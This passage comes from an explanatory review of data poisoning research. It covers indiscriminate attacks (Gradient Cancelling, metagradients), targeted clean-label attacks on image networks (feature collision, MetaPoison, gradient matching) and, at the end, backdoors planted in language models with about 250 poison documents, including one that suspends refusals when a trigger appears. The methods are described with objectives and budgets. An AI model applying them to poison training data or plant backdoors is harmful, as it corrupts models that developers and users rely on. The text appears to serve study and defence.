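A year later, the same three researchers reversed the order of the problem in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023). The attacker first chooses the bad parameters she wants the victim's model to end up with. She gets them by directly editing the parameters of a normally trained model, within a limit on the size of the edit, until it performs badly. She then looks for data that would make training stop at those parameters. The attack, called Gradient Cancelling, refines an earlier one by Koh and colleagues.

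Gradient descent stops moving where the average gradient is zero. At the bad parameters $\theta$ the clean data produce a gradient $g_c(\theta)$ that pulls the model back towards good performance, so the poison samples have to pull equally hard in the opposite direction. With $\varepsilon$ for the ratio of poison samples to clean examples and $g_p(\theta)$ for the average gradient on the poison, the attacker minimises

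$$\tfrac12\,\big\lVert g_c(\theta)+\varepsilon\, g_p(\theta)\big\rVert^2$$

by adjusting the poisoned images. The parameters $\theta$ stay fixed throughout, so like BetaPoisoning this attack never retrains the target while it crafts the samples. Unlike BetaPoisoning, it requires the target's architecture and the clean training data.

### Which parameters a budget can reach

With too few poison samples the attacker can't cancel the clean gradient at all, and logistic regression shows why. Write the two labels as $+1$ and $-1$, and let $t$ be the classifier's score for an example multiplied by the label. Then $t$ is positive when the answer is right, and its size measures the classifier's confidence. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-t})$. The inner product of $\theta$ with the gradient on one example works out as

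$$\langle\theta,g\rangle=\frac{-t}{1+e^{t}} .$$

On clean examples that the bad classifier gets wrong, $t$ is negative and this quantity is positive. The poison has to contribute enough negative values to bring the total to zero. But the expression never falls below about $-0.278$, however extreme the sample is. The attacker therefore needs

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle\theta,g_c(\theta)\rangle}{0.278},\,0\right\}.$$

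Lu and colleagues show that for logistic regression, a budget above $\tau$ is also sufficient if poison samples may lie anywhere. Computing $\tau$ takes one pass over the clean data and no training.

If a classifier gets every clean example wrong with $t=-1$, the formula gives $\tau\approx2.6$, so the attacker needs 2.6 poison samples for each clean example. Dividing all its parameters by ten still leaves every example wrong, but $t$ becomes $-0.1$ and $\tau$ falls to about 0.19. The threshold therefore applies only to reaching one particular set of parameters and does not limit the loss of accuracy. Lu and colleagues saw the same effect on MNIST. When they halved the bad parameters for logistic regression, $\tau$ fell from 1.15 to 0.54, and the accuracy lost to 3 per cent poison rose from 23 to 44 points.

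The result also depends on the loss. With least squares, a sample's influence grows without limit as it moves farther away, so an attacker with any budget above zero can reach any target. In the earlier example with two clusters, a single sample placed beyond $p=100$ would have been enough.

For neural networks, the threshold rules out budgets that are too small but doesn't guarantee that a larger one can reach the target. The gradient must vanish in every layer, whereas the formula checks a single number computed from the last one. The threshold also depends on the number of classes. With ten classes, the proven constant is about 1.1 instead of 0.278, which makes the threshold four times lower. Lu and colleagues nevertheless report the two-class threshold throughout because it matched their experiments better. By that measure, their bad parameters for ResNet-18 required $\varepsilon=1.29$,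 which means more poison than clean data. The proven threshold would be about 0.3, still ten times the usual budget of 0.03.

The attack could not reach its targets with that budget, but the models it produced were still much less accurate than those from TGDA. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, at $\varepsilon=0.03$. For the last column, Lu and colleagues clipped the poisoned images to the range of values in the clean data, which they did only on MNIST.

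| Target and dataset | TGDA | Gradient Cancelling | Gradient Cancelling, clipped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.79 | 22.97 | 11.28 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 1.50 | 6.10 | 3.25 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 1.11 | 9.55 | 5.87 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.54 | 13.73 | – |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 4.42 | 13.22 | – |

Clipping removed between 39 and 51 per cent of the damage on MNIST, and it seems to remove more on CIFAR-10. When Engstrom and colleagues ran Gradient Cancelling on CIFAR-10 with valid pixel values, a smaller residual network and 2.5 per cent poison, accuracy fell by less than one point. They attribute the difference from the published figure to the limit on pixel values. The width of the permitted region also mattered for linear classifiers, but here it determines whether the attack works or has little effect.

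Another reason for caution is that Lu and colleagues retrained from scratch for every test, but always from the same random seed, the number that fixes the starting values. Poison that makes the gradient vanish at one point doesn't ensure that gradient descent will reach that point from different starting values, and a network's loss surface has many other points where it could stop.

### Differentiating a whole training run

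Engstrom and colleagues returned to the direct approach and removed its approximations. They treat the poison samples $z$ as settings of the training program $\mathcal{A}$, which produces a trained model. A function $\phi$ measures that model's loss on validation data. The metagradient is the derivative of $\phi(\mathcal{A}(z))$ with respect to $z$, taken through every step of training.

Suppose training has $T$ steps. Step $t$ turns the state $s_t$ (the parameters and anything else that the training program carries forward) into $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,z)$. By the chain rule,

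$$\nabla_z\,\phi(\mathcal{A}(z))=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial\phi(s_T)}{\partial s_t}\cdot\frac{\partial h_{t-1}(s_{t-1},z)}{\partial z}.$$

The second factor describes how the poison changes the model in a single step, and the first describes how that change carries through to the end of training. The program can easily compute the first factor for step $t$ from the one for step $t+1$, so it must go through the states in the reverse of the order in which training produces them.

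Saving every state of the model, the obvious solution, takes a lot of storage. If the model has a billion parameters at four bytes each, one state fills at least four gigabytes, and 1,000 states fill at least four terabytes. Standard software for automatic differentiation also stores the intermediate results of every operation, so it would need terabytes even for a toy task such as MNIST.

Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, saves only a few states and recreates the others when it needs them. This works if training is deterministic, meaning that the order of the data and every random choice are fixed in advance. Restarting from a saved state then reproduces exactly the same later states. The user picks a number $k$, and the algorithm divides training into $k$ segments, each segment into $k$ pieces, and so on. With $T=1{,}000$ and $k=10$ it runs as follows:

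1. Train once and save the state at the start of each segment of 100 steps, which makes ten saved states.
2. Go back to the start of the last segment, run its 100 steps again, and save every tenth state.
3. Go back to the start of the last ten steps, run them again, and save every state.
4. Differentiate through these ten steps from last to first, delete their states, and do the same for the ten steps before them. When a segment is finished, move to the one before it.

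The program holds at most about 30 states at a time. It runs each training step three times to recover the states and once more to differentiate it, so one metagradient takes the equivalent of four training runs. In general, REPLAY stores on the order of $k\log_k(T)$ states and trains $1+\log_k(T)$ times. With $k=2$, it would store about 20 states but require about 11 runs.

Four runs somewhat understates the time needed. A training step includes a backward pass that computes a gradient, and differentiating the step requires a backward pass over that backward pass, which takes two to three times as many operations. The software that speeds up ordinary training doesn't yet support this calculation. Still, the method needs only a modest multiple of the computation used to train the model, whereas inverting a Hessian becomes impossible for networks of any useful size. Engstrom and colleagues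 computed metagradients for models with up to two billion parameters, though they used the large models to select good training data, not to poison it.

### Making training smooth enough

An exact metagradient can still be useless. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training programs, it often returned infinite values, and the metagradients generally did not help improve the settings. The problem is the function being differentiated. If a slight change to a training image can send the model into a different valley, the slope at one point predicts very little about the loss a short distance away.

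They call a training program metasmooth if its outcome changes steadily as its settings change, and they measure this with three training runs. The first uses the original images. The second adds a small random perturbation to 1,000 of them, and the third adds the same perturbation at twice the size. Writing $\theta^{(0)}$, $\theta^{(1)}$ and $\theta^{(2)}$ for the three sets of trained parameters, the score is

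$$\widehat{S}=\sum_j \frac{d_j}{\sum_i d_i}\;\mathrm{sign}\big(\theta^{(1)}_j-\theta^{(0)}_j\big)\;\mathrm{sign}\big(\theta^{(2)}_j-\theta^{(1)}_j\big),\qquad d_j=\big|\theta^{(2)}_j-\theta^{(0)}_j\big| .$$

A parameter adds to the score if it moves in the same direction both times and subtracts from it if it reverses direction. Parameters that move further overall count for more. The score lies between $-1$ and $1$, and high scores mean smooth training.

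Engstrom and colleagues tried many variants of ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. Ordinary variants scored poorly on smoothness. Widening the layers raised the score, as did scaling down the network's final outputs and moving batch normalisation (a layer that rescales values) in front of the non-linear functions. The smoothest variants were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones. The score was also a good predictor of how far metagradients could raise the validation loss.

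These changes make the attack feasible, but the attacker can make them only in her own copy of the training program, and the victim may well train an ordinary network without them.

### From 92 to 78 per cent

Engstrom and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training images, 10,000 validation images and 10,000 test images for their poisoning experiment. The attacker may replace 1,000 training images (2.5 per cent) and can alter both their pixels and labels, as long as the pixel values remain valid. At each step, the attacker computes the metagradient of the loss on a batch of validation images, moves each of these pixel and label values by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and resets any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit.

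Test accuracy fell from 92 to 78 per cent. Engstrom and colleagues report that a single-layer network trained on clean data reaches 83 per cent, so the poison lowered accuracy by more than the deeper network had raised it. The drop of about 14 points is more than five times the percentage of training data that was poisoned, the kind of ratio that Lu and colleagues had hoped for in 2022.

Training takes 12 passes over the data according to the main text and 18 according to an appendix. At 250 images per step, that makes 1,920 or 2,880 steps, so one metagradient takes slightly more computing resources than in the example with 1,000 steps. The attack requires many metagradients, and the attacker has to compute them one after another because each update to the poison starts from the result of the previous one.

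The attacker in this experiment has the whole training set, the learning algorithm and validation images from the same source, and lacks only the test images. She doesn't need the victim's random seed. For every step of the attack, Engstrom and colleagues trained a new model from new starting values on reshuffled data and measured its test accuracy, which is better evidence than a result from one shared seed.

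There is less evidence on whether the poison works on other architectures. Engstrom and colleagues used the finished poison to train the corresponding standard network, which lacks the changes that make training smooth. Its accuracy fell from 92.8 to 82.6 per cent, roughly 70 per cent of the drop in the network the poison was designed for. But the two networks are similar, so the result is weak evidence of how the poison would affect a much deeper network or one of a different design.

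Part of the metagradient attack's advantage over Gradient Cancelling may come from optimising both images and labels. Lu and colleagues optimised only the images in their own experiments. Wrong labels alone can't explain the advantage, since flipping labels at a budget of 3 per cent lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.16 points. The attacks also differ in that one replaces clean images and the other adds to them, but this probably matters little. When Lu and colleagues tried Gradient Cancelling both ways on MNIST, the drops in accuracy differed by at most a quarter of a point.

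### Attacks that alter all the training data

Some methods reduce a network's accuracy much further, but they have a different purpose. Unlearnable examples are images that their owner has altered slightly so that nobody can usefully train a network on them. A photographer might do this before publishing her pictures. The best-known method, error-minimising noise, adds a faint pattern to every image, and the pattern makes the image's label easy to predict. The network learns to rely on these patterns and learns little about what the pictures show, so it does badly on test images, which lack the patterns.

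In the mathematical statement the difference is small. The inner problem minimises the loss on $\mathcal{D}_p$ alone, the altered data, and no longer on $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{tr}}\cup\mathcal{D}_p$. Lu and colleagues tested how much this matters in their 2022 paper by applying error-minimising noise to different shares of CIFAR-10 and training ResNet-18 on the result:

| Share of training images altered | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
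|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Test accuracy, % | 94.95 | 94.38 | 93.10 | 91.90 | 86.85 | 19.93 |

Even with four fifths of the images altered, the network learned enough from the remaining fifth to reach 87 per cent accuracy. Some of the loss up to that point probably comes from having fewer clean images and would also occur if the owner withheld the altered ones. Accuracy collapses only when no clean data are left. At a budget of 3 per cent, the same noise lowered accuracy by 0.19 points.

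Neural tangent attacks, like unlearnable examples, alter the training set as a whole. They compute their perturbations from a simplified mathematical description of very wide networks. Cinà and colleagues' objection to attacks that control almost all the data applies to both methods, so the accuracies of around 20 per cent in this literature do not show what someone who contributes a small share of a dataset can do.

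### Are networks harder to poison than linear models?

Results up to 2022 seemed to show that neural networks are harder to poison than linear classifiers. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues on MNIST, every attack did more damage to logistic regression than to either neural network, and the convolutional network was the hardest to harm. Wrong labels had almost no effect on the networks, which lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points of accuracy even when there were as many mislabelled images as clean ones.

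An unsuccessful attack, however, shows only that this particular attack doesn't work. With a poisoning budget of 3 per cent, MetaPoison, which was designed for targeted attacks and looks only two training steps ahead, lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 2 points. TGDA lowered it by 5.5 points, and Gradient Cancelling without pixel limits by 13.7. With the poison restricted to valid pixels, Engstrom and colleagues increased the drop on ResNet-9 from less than 1 point to 14 by replacing Gradient Cancelling with metagradients. Much of the networks' apparent resistance arose because attackers could not calculate what their poison would do after a full training run.

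At this budget, Gradient Cancelling lowered accuracy on MNIST by 23 points for logistic regression and by 6 to 10 points for the two networks. This is no evidence that the networks resisted better, because Lu and colleagues gave the attack a much worse model to aim for in the linear case. The bad parameters they chose had lost 71 points of accuracy for logistic regression, 20 for the fully connected network and 25 for the convolutional one. The attack achieved 32 per cent of the intended damage on logistic regression, 30 per cent on the fully connected network and 39 per cent on the convolutional one. With clipped pixels, the figures were 16, 16 and 24 per cent. At a budget of 10 per cent, however, logistic regression came closest to its target.

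The choice of dataset also complicates the comparison. TGDA lowered the accuracy of one convolutional network by 1.1 points on MNIST and of another by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10. That difference is larger than the one between logistic regression and the neural networks on MNIST. Suya and colleagues found even larger differences between datasets for linear classifiers, so comparing a network on one task with a linear model on another can't show which kind of model is easier to poison. Engstrom and colleagues ran the metagradient attack only on ResNet-9. A fair test would run it on both kinds of model, with the same data and the same limits on pixels and labels.

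Networks seem to have some resistance to crude poison. Random label errors barely affect them but lower the accuracy of logistic regression by 1.5 points at a budget of 3 per cent. This fits the idea that a network can bend its boundary around bad examples without changing its predictions elsewhere. The evidence that networks generally resist carefully optimised poison is much weaker, and the fall to 78 per cent accuracy counts against it. At present, the computation and knowledge an attack requires protect a network better than its own resistance does. BetaPoisoning took about ten seconds and required no knowledge of the target's parameters, while the metagradient attack takes several training runs for every step and requires the victim's training set and algorithm. The largest image network poisoned in these experiments was ResNet-34, and the strongest attack with valid pixels has been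 shown only on a nine-layer network.

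## Changing a network's answer on one chosen input

An attacker who wants a single wrong answer, unlike one who wants general damage, already knows a training example that would produce it: the chosen input with the wrong label. Neural networks can fit almost any labels, so a network trained on this example would probably learn the error. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) starts from this observation. The attacker usually can't insert the example, because she doesn't control the labels or because a person checking them would notice, but she can try to imitate its effect with slightly altered images that keep their correct labels.

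The budget threshold of Lu and colleagues gives an idea of how much easier it is to change one answer than to make a network generally bad. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) moved the parameters of a clean ResNet-18 in a single gradient step, just far enough that it got one CIFAR-10 test image wrong. They then computed the threshold for the new parameters. The averages they list lie between 0.0004 and 0.0034, compared with roughly 0.3 for the generally bad ResNet-18 of Lu and colleagues. A budget of 1 per cent is therefore far too small to produce that generally bad model, but the threshold doesn't rule out the single error. This only hints that targeted attacks should work, because for networks a budget above the threshold may still be too small.

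### Colliding with the target's features

The earliest of these shortcuts ignores training altogether. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), the attacker takes an ordinary image $x_b$ from the class she wants the network to name and alters it until the network's last layer can't tell it from the target $x_t$:

$$x_p=\arg\min_x\;\lVert f(x)-f(x_t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-x_b\rVert^2 .$$

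Here $f(x)$ is the list of features that reaches the last layer, and $\beta$ controls how closely the poison sample must resemble the original image. If the original image is a dog and the target is a fish, the poison sample looks like a dog to a person but has the features of that fish. A victim who fits the last layer to this sample, labeled as a dog, has to move the boundary so that those features fall on the dog side, which puts the real fish there too.

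Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. They froze every layer except the last, which they trained on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. They used each of 1,099 test images as the target in turn, and a single poison image succeeded every time, even when no pixel could change by more than 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples to fit, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that attackers should not expect 100 per cent success in general, and the victim here trained only a linear classifier.

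Shafahi and colleagues also let all the layers of a small, already trained CIFAR-10 network change. A single poison sample then failed, because the early layers adjusted so that the poison's features moved back among those of its own class while the target's stayed where they were. To prevent this separation, they first blended a copy of the target, at 30 per cent opacity, into each of 50 images. With these 50 samples, the network classified a target bird as a dog in about 60 per cent of trials.

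Another difficulty is that two networks rarely compute the same features, so a collision in the attacker's network may not be one in the victim's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, relaxed the requirement. Their attack, Convex Polytope, surrounds the target with several poison samples by minimising

$$\Big\lVert f(x_t)-\sum_{j} c_j\, f\big(x_p^{(j)}\big)\Big\rVert^2,\qquad c_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j c_j=1 ,$$

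added up over several surrogate networks and scaled so that none of them dominates. If the distance reaches zero, the target's features are a weighted average of the poison's features. Any last layer that assigns all the poison samples to one class must then put the target there as well, for the same reason that a linear classifier calls a blend of clear ships a ship. Zhu and colleagues report success rates above 50 per cent on networks other than their surrogates, with 1 per cent of the training set poisoned.

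According to Goldblum and colleagues, the inventors of the later Bullseye Polytope attack noticed that the target often lay far from the middle of the surrounding shape, where a small difference between networks could push it out. So they made the target the plain average of the poison samples. On the same type of graphics processor, one Bullseye attack took Xu and colleagues 100 seconds, while Convex Polytope took more than an hour.

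All these methods assume that the victim's features stay roughly as the attacker found them, but a victim who trains from random starting values begins without those features. Geiping and colleagues tested both kinds of collision objective against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Feature collision succeeded 1.25 per cent of the time and Bullseye 3.75 per cent. Both did much better against a six-layer network, but in that test the attacker could change the pixels twice as much.

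### Looking two steps ahead

To attack training from scratch, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, went back to the bilevel problem and simulated only two steps of training. Starting from parameters $\theta_0$, the attacker computes

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\eta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_0,X_p),\qquad
\theta_2=\theta_1-\eta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_1,X_p),$$

where $X_p$ stands for the poison images and $\mathcal{L}$ for the training loss. She then changes the images so that at $\theta_2$ the network is closer to giving the target the wrong label.

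Poison crafted on a single network worked only on that network at that point in its training. Huang and colleagues therefore average over 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training. After every change to the poison, they train each surrogate for one more epoch (one pass over the data), and they restart a surrogate from random values when it finishes training. The poison has to move the networks toward the attacker's chosen answer both early and late in training, and from many starting points.

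Two steps is far fewer than the 60 to 200 that Muñoz-González and colleagues had used for deep networks. Huang and colleagues argue that the first steps supply most of the derivative, and that an exact derivative for one training run would overfit to that run's random choices. This seems to hold for attacks on a single target, but less so for attacks meant to cause general damage, where later attacks did far more harm by computing metagradients through the whole of training.

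Huang and colleagues crafted 500 poison samples, 1 per cent of CIFAR-10, by changing pixel values by at most 8 and shifting the colours slightly. The attack succeeded in 40 to 90 per cent of cases when the victim trained a network from scratch, depending on the architecture and the two classes. If the victim only fine-tuned a trained network, about 25 poison samples were enough for a 100 per cent success rate.

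Crafting the 500 samples took about six hours on one graphics processor. Geiping and colleagues estimate that this took as much computation as nearly 8,900 epochs of training, or more than 200 training runs of the length they used. They estimate that the same work on ImageNet would take over 500 days on one processor.

### Matching the gradient of the wanted error

Witches' Brew needs no simulated training at all. The attacker takes one trained network with parameters $\theta$ and computes $g_t$, the gradient that the target would produce if it appeared in the training set with the wrong label. She then alters her poison images, which carry correct labels, until their combined gradient $g_p$ points the same way. The quantity she minimises is

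$$1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and $-1$ when they point in opposite directions. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction, because the length of gradients changes greatly during training.

The reason why this imitates training on the mislabelled target lies in a single step of gradient descent. Suppose the victim's training data produce the gradient $g$, and let $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ be the loss of the target with the wrong label. After a small step of size $\eta$,

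$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta-\eta g)\;\approx\;L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta)-\eta\,\langle g_t,\,g\rangle .$$

Whenever the inner product is positive, the victim's ordinary training step also makes the wrong answer more likely, even though the target isn't in the training data. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the steps are small enough and the gradients stay aligned by some fixed margin, training approaches a point where the gradient of $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is zero.

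The alignment condition is strong, because the attacker aligns the gradients at one set of parameters, while the victim's network passes through thousands of others during training. The poison is also only a small part of the data that determine $g$. The proof therefore shows how the attack can work but doesn't guarantee that it will. Measurements by Geiping and colleagues provide support. When they trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned data, the average alignment stayed positive in every epoch, whereas on clean data it turned negative after the first phase of training.

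The attacker starts from random small changes to images of the wanted class, improves them over 250 steps, repeats this eight times and keeps the best set. Random crops and flips, which most victims apply to their training images, at first cut the attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 100 to 32.5 per cent. Success rose to 91 per cent once the attacker also applied random crops and flips while crafting the changes.

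Since $\theta$ never changes, each step involves only the poison images and one network, which the attacker can download for ImageNet. Geiping and colleagues crafted their ImageNet poison in less than four hours of processor time. They altered 0.05 per cent of the images, changing each pixel value by at most 8. They then trained one ResNet-18 from scratch for each of ten targets, and eight of the ten networks gave the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

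The table collects typical results for the attacks. The figure for Convex Polytope comes from a later test under its original conditions, described below.

| Attack | Victim's training | Data | Poison budget | Largest pixel change (of 255) | Success, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Feature collision | InceptionV3, last layer only | ImageNet dogs and fish | 1 image (0.06%) | 2 | 100 |
| Feature collision with overlay | Small AlexNet, all layers fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 | 50 images (0.1%) | no fixed limit | about 60 |
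| Convex Polytope | ResNet-18, last layer only | CIFAR-10, 500 images | 5 images (1%) | 25.5 | 88 |
| MetaPoison | ResNet-20, from scratch | CIFAR-10 | 500 images (1%) | 8, plus colour shift | 72 |
| Gradient matching | ResNet-18, from scratch | CIFAR-10 | 500 images (1%) | 16 | 90 |
| Gradient matching | ResNet-18, from scratch | ImageNet | about 640 images (0.05%) | 8 | 80 |

### The attacks under common conditions

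The rows of this table differ in almost every respect, so the table can't be used to rank the attacks. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt several published experiments in one framework and changed one condition at a time. They ran 100 trials for each result, with random targets and classes. Under the original conditions, feature collision succeeded 92 per cent of the time and Convex Polytope 88 per cent. The original experiments used networks trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. With plain gradient descent and random crops and flips, both standard for image networks, success fell to 51 per cent for feature collision and 19 per cent for Convex Polytope.

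Schwarzschild and colleagues found that limiting pixel changes to 8 weakened every attack they tested. The original limits had been so loose that some supposedly inconspicuous images looked wrong at a glance, including a cat that feature collision had made unrecognisable. They also object to stating the poisoning budget as a percentage, because they found that the success rate can depend strongly on dataset size even when the percentage is constant, and nobody had standardised dataset size.

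In one of their benchmark's tests, the network is trained from scratch and the attacker may alter 1 per cent of CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by at most 8. Feature collision and Convex Polytope never succeeded against ResNet-18 in 100 attempts. Geiping and colleagues ran gradient matching on the same 100 cases and succeeded in 45 per cent with one surrogate and 55 per cent with four. In their own test, which allowed twice the pixel change and used only ten targets, it succeeded 90 per cent of the time. The ranking of methods isn't stable either. Goldblum and colleagues report that Bullseye Polytope beat gradient matching on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

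Tom Goldstein co-wrote the benchmark as well as the papers on feature collision, Convex Polytope, MetaPoison and gradient matching. The sobering results therefore come partly from the attacks' inventors, which makes the results more credible, but outside researchers had not yet checked them.

### Easy and hard targets

Xu and colleagues, a different group, tested gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes. They targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with a poisoning budget of 1 per cent, and trained eight new ResNet-18 victims for every attack. The average success rate was 79 per cent, but few attacks were close to that. Of the 900 attacks, 59 per cent succeeded against all eight victims, while 17 per cent succeeded against three or fewer.

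Geiping and colleagues illustrate targeted poisoning with an attacker who wants a scanner to classify one particular suitcase as safe. She can't switch to an easier suitcase, so the average success rate over random targets is a poor estimate of her own chances.

Shafahi and colleagues had already seen a difference of this kind in 2018. Their attack succeeded on 70 per cent of the aeroplanes that the clean network was least sure about, compared with 53 per cent of randomly chosen ones. Xu and colleagues looked for a measure that would predict this difference. They trained clean networks from 100 random starting points for 40 epochs each and checked after every epoch whether the network classified the target correctly. They call the share of correct classifications across these 4,000 checks the target's ergodic prediction accuracy. The attack succeeded 94 per cent of the time among the 50 aeroplanes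 with the lowest scores and 47 per cent of the time among the 50 with the highest.

Some of that gap may not be due to poisoning, because clean networks usually misclassify images with very low scores anyway. Across all ten classes, the clean model already gave the answer the attacker wanted in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of target and wrong class. Xu and colleagues removed these when they compared wrong classes, but don't report removing them when they compared high and low scores. The score also predicts success mainly at the extremes. For 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only $-0.14$, so it explained about 2 per cent of the variation.

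The attack's success rate also depends on which wrong class the attacker wants. The network misclassified ships as the easiest class in 93 per cent of trials and as the hardest in 67 per cent.

Adding more poison does not reliably make an attack on a hard target succeed. For ten images with high scores, raising the budget from 1 to 5 per cent increased the success rate only from 64 to 73 per cent. For ten images with low scores, the attack still succeeded 70 per cent of the time at a budget of 0.1 per cent. This pattern did not hold on Tiny-ImageNet, where in one test the attack did worst on the images that should have been easiest. Xu and colleagues suspect that networks trained on only 500 images per class behave too erratically for the score to be very informative. It is therefore unclear which targets are hard on larger and more varied datasets.

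### What four hours of computation can achieve

Gradient matching largely removed the computational obstacle to crafting poisons that cause a single chosen error. On ImageNet, it needs an estimated 1/3,000 or so of the computation MetaPoison would, and the attacker doesn't have to train an ImageNet model. The saving depends on having one known gradient to match, so it doesn't carry over directly to attacks that lower a network's overall accuracy. The attacker must also repeat the computation for every new target.

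In the ImageNet experiments, the attacker knew the victim's architecture and had a copy already trained on the clean version of the same data. The budget was also larger than it sounds, because gradient matching takes all its poison images from the class that the attacker wants the network to name. On CIFAR-10, 1 per cent of the data is a tenth of one class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, so 0.05 per cent of the data is about half a class, and 0.1 per cent, the budget for the tests on other ImageNet architectures, is practically a whole class. To have an otter classified as a Labrador, the attacker would have to alter half the Labradors in the dataset or more. Huang and colleagues had pointed out that the size of the class limits the number of poison images, and suggested spreading the poison over several classes. When they tried this on CIFAR-10 with a total budget of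 10 per cent, they succeeded in 40 to 50 per cent of cases.

The attacker altered 500 images in CIFAR-10 and about 640 in ImageNet, which is some 25 times as large. The number of poison samples needed for one error might therefore hardly grow with the dataset. But the ImageNet images, at 224 by 224 pixels, also have 49 times as many pixels in which to hide a signal, and ten targets are too few to separate the effect of dataset size from that of image resolution.

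## How much poison a larger model needs

Language models offer a clearer test than CIFAR-10 and ImageNet of whether an attacker needs more poison samples as the dataset grows. Researchers have trained the same kind of model at several sizes and varied the poison and the clean text separately. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. In pretraining, its developer trains it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes it on far fewer examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. An attacker might poison the data at either stage.

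### The dilution argument

One argument that larger models should be safer is that developers train them on more text, so an attack that needs a fixed share of the text would get harder as models grow. Under a widely used rule from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation, so a model with 13 billion parameters gets 260 billion tokens.

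Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues set that share at 0.1 per cent. For a model with 13 billion parameters, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

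The whole argument depends on the premise about shares, which fails for the backdoors that researchers have tested but holds up much better for general damage to a model.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poison documents at random through the training text. They repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

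Their backdoor makes the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears in its input. Each poison document begins as ordinary text and continues with the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can be measured only after the model has learned to refuse them.

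Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to guessing each token from 20 equally likely candidates. They had every model continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They considered the text noticeably degraded if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

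With 250 poison documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest.

The number of poison documents required lies somewhere between 100 and 250 at each model size, so it could still differ between sizes by a factor of up to 2.5. The runs with 500 poison documents give finer evidence, because the backdoor took hold after about the same number of them at every model size. The runs with half and double the text vary the clean data fourfold while the model stays the same. Without them, one could suspect that dilution does weaken the poison but that larger models happen to make up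 for it.

On average, the smallest model was trained on one poison document in every 48 million tokens, and the largest on one in every billion. The largest model must therefore have retained most of what it learned from each poison document through about a billion tokens of clean text before the next one.

### What the number does depend on

To find out which properties of the mixture matter, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. Over 300 training steps they varied the share of poison from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack success rate again depended on the number of poison samples.

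A training step processes a batch of examples together, and the attack needed somewhat more poison samples in total when each poisoned batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack needs a certain number of successive steps that include poison. Another test fits this idea. They took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost the end of Pythia's training, and trained each one on batches made up entirely of poison. Four batches were enough regardless of how much clean text the model had already processed. But a batch holds 1,024 sequences, so four of them contain more than 4,000 poison samples.

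Count also dominated in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. They raised the quantity of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with little effect on the attack. For $\beta$ poison samples in a dataset of $n$ examples, they fitted the attack success rate (ASR) with the formula

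$$\mathrm{ASR}=0.86\;n^{-0.86^{\beta}} .$$

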